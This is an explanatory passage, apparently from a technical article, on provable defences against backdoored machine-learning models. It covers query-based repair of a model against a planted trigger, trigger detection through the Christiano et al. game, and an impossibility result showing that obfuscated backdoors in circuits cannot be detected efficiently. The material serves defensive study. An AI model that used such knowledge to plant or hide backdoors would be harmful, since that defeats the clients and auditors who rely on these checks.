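The guarantee compares the repaired model with a clean one that depends only on the task. If the delivered model is accurate enough, the repaired model must behave almost exactly like the clean one, so the provider's choice of data, loss, parameters or random numbers has almost no influence on the result. The repaired model can still make mistakes, but they are ones a clean model might also make.

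The guarantee applies when the delivered model is accurate on average and the task has the required structure. The client can check the model's average accuracy with ordinary test data, but usually has to assume that the task has the required structure.

In one construction, the correct answer is close to a linear function of n input numbers, and the inputs are spread evenly over a known region without dents or holes. The attacker chooses an input x\*, and the client needs its answer. The client does the following:

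1. Draw a random point x from the region.
2. Draw a second point x′ on the line from x\* through x, choosing the distance so that x′ on its own is also evenly distributed over the region.
3. Ask the model for its answers at x and x′, and extend the straight line through them back to x\*.
4. Repeat this several times and take the median.

Suppose the model outputs 6 at a distance of 0.8 from x\* and 7 at a distance of 1. The output rises by 5 per unit of distance, so it must be 2 at x\*. If the provider has planted an output of 10 at x\*, it doesn't affect this calculation, because the client never queries the model at x\*.

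The method magnifies small errors. If the two answers were 6.01 and 6.99, the result would be 2.09, so errors of 0.01 would become an error of 0.09. This gets worse when the input has more numbers, because random points then tend to lie far from x\* and at similar distances from it. If x\* is the centre of a 100-dimensional ball with radius 1, half of the points in the ball are more than 0.993 away from it.

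To get a result within δ of the clean model's answer, the theorem requires the delivered model to be within δ/(20n) of that answer on most inputs, where n is the number of values in each input. With 6,912 values, the delivered model's error would have to be about 138,000 times smaller than the error allowed in the result. A refined version magnifies errors by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of order n. It also prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down, provided the noise in the true labels is harmless. A similar method works for polynomials but magnifies errors even more.

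Another construction returns a complete clean model. Its inputs are lists of n values, each +1 or −1, with every list equally likely. Any function of these values is a weighted sum of products of the inputs. For example, the majority of three values is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The method requires the labels to be close to a function in which every non-zero weight has size at least τ. An accurate delivered model has almost the same weights as that function, so the products that matter are the ones with large weights in the model. The client finds them by querying the model, then estimates their weights from its own labelled data. Any accurate model leads to the same list of products, so the provider has no way to pass on a backdoor.

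For some tasks, this is believed to be much faster than learning from random examples alone. One such task is learning a yes-or-no function that depends on only log₂ n of its n inputs, for which τ is 2/n. But the theorem also requires the delivered model's error rate to be at most (τ/12)². With 64 inputs, that is fewer than seven errors per million. To be 95% confident of this, the client would need about 440,000 test cases without a mistake.

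No method of this kind can help with every task. If the correct answer for each input were an independent coin toss, the model's answers on other inputs would give the client no information about x\*, so querying the model would be no better than collecting labelled examples. Traffic signs have more structure than that, but photographs are not spread evenly over a known region, and a sign's class is not close to a simple formula in its pixel values. The proved methods therefore do not cover the traffic-sign classifier.

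### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

The client can leave the model unrepaired and try to reject triggered inputs as they arrive. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a game to study when this is possible. The attacker picks a function f from an agreed class, and the game then draws a trigger x\* at random from the ordinary inputs. Next, the attacker picks a function f\* from the same class that gives a different answer from f at x\* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, including a full description of the function, and has to say which pair it received.

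The trigger must be random, because an attacker that could choose x\* could easily plant an undetectable backdoor. An attacker limited to a random trigger is weaker than the traffic-sign provider, which chooses the yellow square. In *Oblivious Defense*, the attacker can choose the input.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to ε times the VC dimension of the class, up to the 50% it could get by guessing. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible combination of yes and no answers.

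To reach that level, the defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from them and uses it to predict the answer for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function. Suppose the VC dimension is 10 and the backdoor changes the answer on at most one in a million random inputs (ε). Each sample of about 200,000 inputs then has at most a 20% chance of including one where the backdoor changed the answer. With enough repetitions, the error rate is at most about 0.015%.

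A large neural network's VC dimension can be in the millions, so this guarantee helps only if the backdoor changes far fewer than one answer in a million. The general method also takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples.

Some classes have an even faster defence. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the tests and reject the input if there are too many. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor changes at most one answer in 2⁴⁰. If the original and backdoored trees disagree on x\*, they must use a combined total of at least 40 tests on it, because otherwise they would disagree on too many other inputs. A random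 input has less than a 0.1% chance of needing 20 or more tests in the original tree. The backdoored tree therefore almost always needs at least 20 for x\*, so the defender can use 20 as the threshold.

For circuits of any reasonable size, no efficient defence can do noticeably better than guessing, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker takes a function whose answers look random, changes its answer at x\* and obfuscates the result, so reading the circuit does not reveal the change. Neural networks can simulate such circuits, so the result also rules out an efficient defence that works for every network, but it does not show that every trained classifier is impossible to defend.
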